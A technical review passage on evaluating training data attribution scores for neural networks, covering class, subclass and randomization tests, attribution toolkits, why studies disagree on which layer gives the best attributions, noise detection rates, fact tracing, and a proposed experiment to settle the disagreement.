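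Hanawa and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked at two-dimensional maps of the hidden states. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for the digits and the TREC questions, but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AG News. The gradient cosine also succeeded more often on the first two datasets (97% and 81%) than on the other two (43% to 65%), so its low rates may be due to the networks as much as to the score. The maps show that the networks separated the subclasses to some extent, but not whether the subclasses affected the predictions.

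For CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues first trained the networks on the full training set and then on 5,000 images from it, because small training samples gave poor accuracy. If the first round used the ten original labels, the networks had already learned the subclasses that the test assumes are hidden. The ranking also leaves out any influence from images used only in the first round.

Neither the class test nor the subclass test measures whether the top-ranked example affected the prediction. A score could pass the class test by returning the same typical toxic comment for every toxic prediction. The last-layer proponents of the Olympic medal article, for example, had little in common with it except the label, and deleting examples ranked this way barely changed predictions. A mislabelled comment that taught the model a wrong association would fail both tests, even if it strongly affected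 the prediction.

### What a random model can reveal

The randomization test is the only one of the three that concerns the model itself, but it is easy to pass. A ranking that depends arbitrarily on the weights, such as a shuffle that uses them as its random seed, would pass because its correlation would be near zero. Influence functions come close to this. They pass easily, but for the small convolutional networks, their top-ranked image had the right class no more often than chance, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

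The labels can also produce a pass. Because the test label is the model's own prediction, the random model presumably supplies a different label for most inputs. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the input cosine with a sign, apart from a constant entry for the bias that is the same for both models. If the random model predicts the same class as the trained one, the two rankings are identical. If it predicts the other class, every score changes sign and the ranking reverses. If the two models agree on half of the test inputs, the correlations of 1 and −1 average to zero and the score passes, although the weights affected only the predicted label.

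Something like this probably happened with the digits. The logistic regression's gradient cosine had a correlation of −0.03, although both models had the same inputs. If the test label had stayed the same, training digits with that label would have tended to rank near the top for both models, and the correlation should have been clearly positive. Keeping the label fixed would make the test harder and more informative.

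A failed check is more informative than a passed one, but the threshold for failure is partly a matter of judgement. Hanawa and colleagues give the range from −0.088 to 0.088 as consistent with no correlation. The last hidden state with the cosine passes, even though its correlation was 0.24 for the digits and 0.60 for Segment. All hidden states together fail because their correlations on the same two datasets were 0.78 and 0.77. (The paper's text names Vehicle instead of Segment, but the cosine's correlation on Vehicle was −0.01.) The correlation was at most 0.26 on the other five networks, so the failure applies to two small networks and not to the method in general.

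High correlations are most likely in networks that change their inputs only a little. Layers with random weights tend to turn similar inputs into similar activations, and the joined hidden states include the earliest layers, which stay closest to the input. If the trained network also keeps similar inputs close together, its rankings will agree with the random network's. The list may then describe the trained model correctly, but it provides no evidence of learning.

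A score from an untrained model can carry some information about training effects. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed scores on randomly initialized models and tested how well they predicted the outputs of models retrained on subsets of 5,000 examples, and how well they detected flipped labels among 1,000 examples. TracIn and influence functions did better than chance on both tests. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients and corrects for directions common in the training data, gave the most consistent results. The data and the architecture evidently determine some of the influence before training starts. A score that changes little under randomization might therefore still help predict the effect of removing data, but it can't explain what distinguishes one trained model from another with the same architecture and data.

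A companion test randomizes the labels instead of the weights. It compares the original model's explanations with those of a second model, which is trained on shuffled labels and so can only memorize noise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that researchers have reported this test only for methods that highlight important input features, but that it could also apply to explanations by example. Applying it to them would require some care, because any score that uses training labels would change simply because the labels did.

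### Toolkits and language models

The three tests have become standard, mainly because retraining on many subsets of the data takes so much computation. Quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* also warns that random variation between training runs can dominate the results of retraining. Quanda is a software toolkit that Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) introduced to evaluate attribution scores for image classifiers. It sorts evaluations into three groups: comparisons with retrained models, usefulness for a task, and heuristics. It classes the class and subclass tests as tasks and the randomization test as a heuristic.

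The toolkit also includes a check for scores that return the same few examples for every test input. It counts the different training examples that appear in the top $k$ across all test inputs and divides by the largest possible number. With 100 test inputs and $k=10$, up to 1,000 different examples could appear. A score that returned the same ten examples for every prediction in each of two classes would get 20/1,000 = 0.02, even though it could pass the same-class test perfectly.

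By 2026, quanda had added ready-made benchmarks for text. The one for the class test uses BERT on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Because QNLI has only two classes, a last-layer gradient cosine passes this test almost by construction. The subclass test would have been more informative, but quanda has no text benchmark for it. *dattri* (2024), another toolkit, focuses on retraining comparisons and detecting wrong labels.

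The same-class test is harder to pass when a model's loss doesn't include class labels, because the score no longer uses the label. *GMValuator* (2023) applied the test to image generators by measuring what share of the top $k$ training images had the same class as the generated image. The best results on digits and CIFAR-10 came from a variant using DreamSim, a general measure of how similar two images look. A high share may therefore reflect visual similarity rather than what the generator learned from those images.

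In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran safety-label and task checks on fine-tuned language models, both of which are versions of the class test. They also checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same source dataset. On Tulu, a collection of 12 instruction datasets, the text encoder GTE-Small and a compact version of LoGra both found an example from the right source 76.6% of the time. But when the scores had to predict the losses of retrained models, LoGra's average rank correlation was 0.10 and the encoder's was 0.01. Although the source check concerns only the top-ranked example and the retraining test concerns whole subsets, these results show that methods can tie on a class-style check and still differ on causal evidence.

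Later evaluations of text generators, including Ran and colleagues' 2026 category tests, use the same basic idea. For GPT-2, Quanda instead tests whether a score finds training texts that state a given fact. One of its measures goes beyond resemblance by training the model for a single step on the retrieved texts and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. This measures the effect of additional training on those texts but doesn't show the effect of having left them out.

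Direct tests by retraining may also come to require less computation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimate how much of the variation between retrained models is training noise and correct for it. On an image classifier, BERT with QNLI and GPT-2, their method needed two to five times fewer retrainings to match the accuracy of the usual procedure, which retrains five times per subset.

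## Why studies of layer choice reach opposite conclusions

Yeh and colleagues recommend the word embeddings, while Vitel and Chhabra recommend the middle attention layers. Their experiments differ in almost every part of the design, so both sets of results can be correct.

| | Yeh and colleagues | Vitel and Chhabra |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | embeddings and last layer; every layer in one small network | embeddings, four groups of attention layers, head |
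| Weights trained | the whole model | small matrices added to the attention layers, and the head; embeddings frozen |
| Training labels | as supplied with the data | 20% flipped |
| Target of the scores | one test input | up to 500 validation examples |
| Examples removed | 10 to 100 of 50,000 (20 to 5,000 of 433,000 on MNLI) | 30% of up to 4,500 |
| Measure | change in the probability of the true class | test accuracy |
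| Models | BERT-small, BERT-base, RoBERTa-Base | 355 million to 7 billion weights |
| Scores | TracIn over 3 to 5 checkpoints; two other methods at the last layer | TracIn, gradient cosine and DataInf at one checkpoint |

### First against last

The two studies mostly agree on the question in their titles, even though the titles seem to contradict each other directly. In both, last-layer scores do poorly unless they are combined by voting. With averaged scores, Vitel and Chhabra found that the embeddings had a higher win rate than the head on all four models, with both TracIn and the cosine. The only close case was the cosine on Qwen, where the embeddings scored 0.19 and the head 0.18.

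The claim that first is not better than last depends on voting, and on the model. These are the accuracies after filtering with TracIn, averaged over the eight tasks:

| Model | How the scores are combined | Embeddings | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | average | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| | vote | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | average | 72.3 | 68.9 |
| | vote | 74.5 | 71.7 |

Voting eliminates the gap on Mistral but leaves a gap of almost three points on Llama, where all four filters do worse than removing examples at random.

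Voting also can't explain why the last layer failed in the deletion tests. Those tests scored the training examples for one input at a time, so no average over inputs could distort the ranking. The last layer may therefore do poorly for different reasons in the two studies.

The studies disagree mainly about embeddings versus middle layers, and the 2022 paper has little evidence on this question. Yeh and colleagues tested intermediate layers only in a four-layer convolutional network for news articles. Removing proponents lowered the probability of the true class by 0.077 with the embeddings and by 0.075 with the next layer. Removing opponents raised it by 0.045 with the embeddings and by 0.022 with the next layer. Results from the second layer of such a small network are weak evidence about the middle of a model with 32 attention layers.

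### Trained and frozen embeddings

TracIn-WE measures how a training step on one comment affects other comments through the vectors of words they share. Freezing the embeddings removes this effect, so the training method should make the embeddings look better in the 2022 results and the attention layers look better in the 2025 results.

The only experiment that compares frozen and trained embeddings had the opposite result. Yeh and colleagues tested comments with little word overlap and found that TracIn-WE did slightly better than the last layer when the embeddings were frozen, but that none of the scores were useful when they were trained. However, the test excluded training comments that share distinctive words with the test comment, for which trained embeddings should matter most. It also left out the middle layers.

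LoRA could also have put the attention layers at a disadvantage in the 2025 study, because their scores come from the small added matrices, each of which gives only partial information about the layer's gradient. A fair test would add a training method that freezes the embeddings and trains all the other weights, to separate the effect of freezing from the effect of LoRA.

### One prediction or a whole validation set

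Averaging over many validation examples favours features that many of them share. If "lazy" occurs in five of 500 validation comments, its average contribution over all 500 is a hundredth of its average over those five. A middle layer that responds to insults in general would lose less, because more of the comments contain an insult of some kind. Averaging should therefore hurt the embeddings more than the middle layers.

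Voting partly tests whether averaging dilutes the embeddings' signal, because it ranks the training examples separately for each validation example before pooling. On Mistral, voting raised TracIn's win rate from 0.50 to 0.76 for the embeddings and from 0.59 to 0.83 for the first eight attention layers. The gap barely changed, so dilution probably isn't why the embeddings did worse on that model. But the votes are still pooled across validation examples, so this result doesn't establish which layers better explain single predictions.

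The number of removed examples should shift the results in the same direction. Suppose again that 80 of 50,000 training comments contain "lazy". Removing 100 comments takes little more than finding those 80. Removing 30% means choosing 15,000, nearly all of them based on small contributions from common words. On MNLI, TracIn-WE still outperformed the last layer when Yeh and colleagues removed up to 5,000 examples, but that is only about 1.2% of the training set. Vitel and Chhabra retrained only after removing 30%, so the percentages tested in the two studies don't overlap.

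The measures also differ in sensitivity. If deleting examples lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.9 to 0.6 for one comment, the deletion test shows a large effect, but test accuracy doesn't change because the comment is still classified as toxic. A filter can improve accuracy by cleaning up the training set as a whole, even if it doesn't identify which examples matter to which prediction. Neither study reports both measures for the same deletions.

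### Model size and choice of score

Yeh and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of model size when they repeated the toxicity experiment with RoBERTa-Base instead of BERT-small and kept the other settings fixed. For proponents, TracIn-WE's lead over last-layer TracIn shrank from 0.087 to 0.031. This fits the idea that embeddings matter less in larger models, although the two models also differ in their pretraining. It also fits the 2025 result that TracIn favours the embeddings on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model in that study, but not on the three larger ones.

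Size can't be the whole explanation, because DataInf does best on the last quarter of RoBERTa-Large's attention layers. The best layer also depends on the score, even when the model and the data stay the same. Vitel and Chhabra isolate only this difference, by applying all their scores to the same trained models. In an appendix, they note that TracIn's accuracy tends to fall from the embeddings to the head across models, roughly as expected from the 2022 paper. DataInf and the cosine often do better than TracIn in the attention layers.

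Part of the disagreement comes from other studies using scores that Yeh and colleagues did not use. DataInf is infeasible to compute on the embeddings, so its good results in the attention layers don't show that those layers would beat the embeddings under the same score.

The choice of checkpoints may matter too. Yeh and colleagues summed scores from checkpoints saved while the loss was still falling, whereas Vitel and Chhabra used only the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. By then a model usually fits most correctly labelled examples, while many with flipped labels still have a high loss and large gradients. That should make wrong labels easier to find, but scores from that checkpoint alone leave out what the model learned earlier from examples it now fits well.

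### The noise detection rate

Both kinds of test require a lot of retraining. For Mistral alone, the 2025 comparison covers 66 combinations of score, layers and method of combining, which takes 5,280 fine-tuning runs across eight tasks and ten repetitions. Vitel and Chhabra therefore propose a substitute, the noise detection rate, which is the share of examples with flipped labels that are marked for removal.

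Suppose a filter removes 1,350 of 4,500 training examples and catches 630 of the 900 wrong labels. The noise detection rate is 630/900, or 70%, compared with 30% for random removal, and about 9% of the remaining 3,150 labels are wrong. Computing the rate requires only the scores and a record of which labels were flipped.

To check the substitute, Vitel and Chhabra correlated it with accuracy after retraining. The table gives the range of rank correlations across their scores.

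| How the scores are combined | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Rank | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Vote | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

They describe the correlations under voting as 0.8 to 0.9. That is true of most scores on Mistral, but the correlation for cosine is 0.4, and no score on Llama falls in that range.

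In their 2026 slides, Vitel and Chhabra suggest using the rate to choose layers, but these correlations may not show that this works. TracIn-WE uses only one layer, so its correlation of 0.8 on Mistral under voting must come from differences between tasks or between repeated runs. With this score, accuracy after filtering ranges from 65.6% on RTE to 87.7% on SST-2. Wrong labels are probably also easier to find in tasks the model does well, so the rate could correlate strongly with accuracy without showing which layer to use for a given task.

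The rate can be misleading on Llama, where the two layers with the highest rates lie outside the groups that gave the best accuracy. It also doesn't reflect which correctly labelled examples the filter removes along with the wrong ones. On the grammar task with RoBERTa, some filters that left wrong labels in the data did better than removing every wrongly labelled example plus some correct ones at random. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that a better substitute would take into account the quality of the removed examples as well as their number.

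### Finding wrong labels and explaining correct predictions

A filter can find wrong labels without measuring similarity, for example by ranking the training examples by their own loss and removing those with the highest. This would probably catch many flipped labels, since a model that hasn't memorized them gives them a low probability. But the ranking would be the same for every test input, so it couldn't explain any particular prediction. Vitel and Chhabra did not include such a filter as a baseline, so it is hard to say how much of a layer's success comes from similarity.

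Yeh and colleagues considered a related test, which uses each training example's influence on itself to find mislabelled examples. They preferred the deletion test because it corresponds more directly to influence on a prediction.

The two tasks also use opposite ends of the ranking. Two scores that place the same examples in the bottom 30% would do equally well on the filtering test, even if they ranked all the other examples differently.

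Mislabelled examples can still appear in an explanation when their average rank is low. On Qwen, Vitel and Chhabra found that mislabelled examples ranked lowest on average in layers 15 to 20, but in many cases the highest-ranked one kept a high rank in those layers. Missing one such example does little harm when filtering, but someone reading a list of five would notice it.

However, the difference between the top and bottom of the list doesn't explain the whole dispute. In the deletion tests, TracIn-WE also beat the last layer at finding opponents, which come from the bottom of the list, and by about as much as it did for proponents.

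The text-generation experiment in the 2025 study is the best evidence that the task affects which layers work best. It had no flipped labels to find, and much later layers performed best. For Qwen, this experiment and the flipped-label one used a model of the same size and, on nearly all tasks, the same learning rate. The data and the measure also changed, but the difference in results suggests that a layer chosen for filtering may be a poor choice for retrieval.

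### Tracing a fact to its source

A third kind of task is to find the texts from which a language model learned a fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) called this fact tracing and introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it. In the setup *TRAK* (2023) describes, researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model to fill in hidden words in a set of abstracts. A method then ranks the abstracts for each fact, ideally placing those that express it near the top.

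The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct abstract, averaged over all facts. If the first correct abstracts for three facts rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45.

Akyürek and colleagues found that gradient scores and scores based on the model's internal representations were both less precise than BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the language model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Akyürek and colleagues named gradient saturation as one of the problems. Once a model has learned a text well, the text's gradient is small, so the text can get a low score even if the model learned the relevant fact from it.

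A text that states a fact doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing*, which studied models trained on web text, BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar, a gradient method, was better at finding examples that change the model's output. Some of these examples reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common, without stating the fact. The two kinds of example overlapped more as the models and their training data grew.

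The best choice of layer should depend on whether a test measures how well a method finds passages that state a fact or how much the retrieved passages change the model's output. Passages that state a fact usually contain the same names as the question, so the first test should favour BM25 and the word embeddings. The second could favour other layers, because a text about different people may still teach the model what kind of answer to give. A layer-by-layer comparison would need both tests to be informative.

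A reader who only wants to find a source doesn't need to choose a layer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches a model's full training data of trillions of tokens for passages that match parts of its output word for word. The system returns the matching documents in real time and works for models with up to 32 billion weights. A match helps a reader check where a statement appears in the data, but it doesn't show that training on that document caused the output. The search also misses sources that state the same fact in other words.

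### Evidence from outside text

Neither of the main studies tested images or image generators. Yeh and colleagues believe their claim about first and last layers holds generally, but they did not test it on every kind of data because the deletion tests take so much computation.

The first layer should have a smaller advantage on images than on text. An embedding layer has separate weights for each word, so only words that two texts share add to their score. The first layer of a convolutional image network applies the same filters everywhere, so by the product identity, its gradient score adds up contributions from all pairs of patches, one from each image. Two images of 32 × 32 pixels, with one patch centred on each pixel, have about a million such pairs, and many show only sky or other plain background.

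Results from the small convolutional network for news articles suggest that an early layer can work without separate weights for each word. The network's second layer also reuses the same filters at every position, yet it did as well as the embeddings for proponents and about half as well for opponents. But the network's inputs were still word vectors, which distinguish texts much better than pixels distinguish images.

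The evidence from images is indirect. The subclass test with MobileNetV2 suggests that the last layer had lost information about similarity, but not that the first layer was the best one for finding influential images.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Finding out which differences matter would require varying them separately on the same model. BERT-base would suit this because it is large enough to have distinct middle layers and small enough to retrain many times. One version would train all the weights, and another would train LoRA matrices and the head with the embeddings frozen. Both would use the same training set, with the same share of flipped labels.

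One would then compute the gradient dot product, gradient cosine and hidden-state cosine for every layer, and add DataInf where feasible. One could evaluate all of these by noise detection rate, without retraining. For the deletion test, five positions would be enough: the embeddings, an early, a middle and a late attention layer, and the head. Running it once with 100 examples removed and once with 30% of the data removed would separate the effect of the number removed from the effect of the task.

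With 40 test inputs, three scores, proponents and opponents, and ten retrainings for each setting, the deletion tests would take 48,000 training runs. Yeh and colleagues counted the same number for their toxicity experiment, but each run would take longer with BERT-base than with their two-layer model. The filtering tests would add only a few hundred runs per task, because they need one ranking for the whole validation set instead of one for each input.

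The results would distinguish the two main explanations as follows. Each cell gives the layer that should do best.

| If the disagreement comes from | Deletion, all weights trained | Deletion, embeddings frozen | Filtering, all weights trained | Filtering, embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the training method | embeddings | middle | embeddings | middle |
| the task | embeddings | embeddings | middle | middle |

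If the studies disagree because they use different scores, the best layer should change with the score within each column. If they disagree because their models differ in size, the same layer should be best in all four columns, and a different layer should be best when the experiment is repeated on a larger model.

Both explanations in the table predict the published results, because the main deletion tests belong in the first column and the 2025 filtering tests in the last. Tests that belong in the two middle columns would show which explanation is right.
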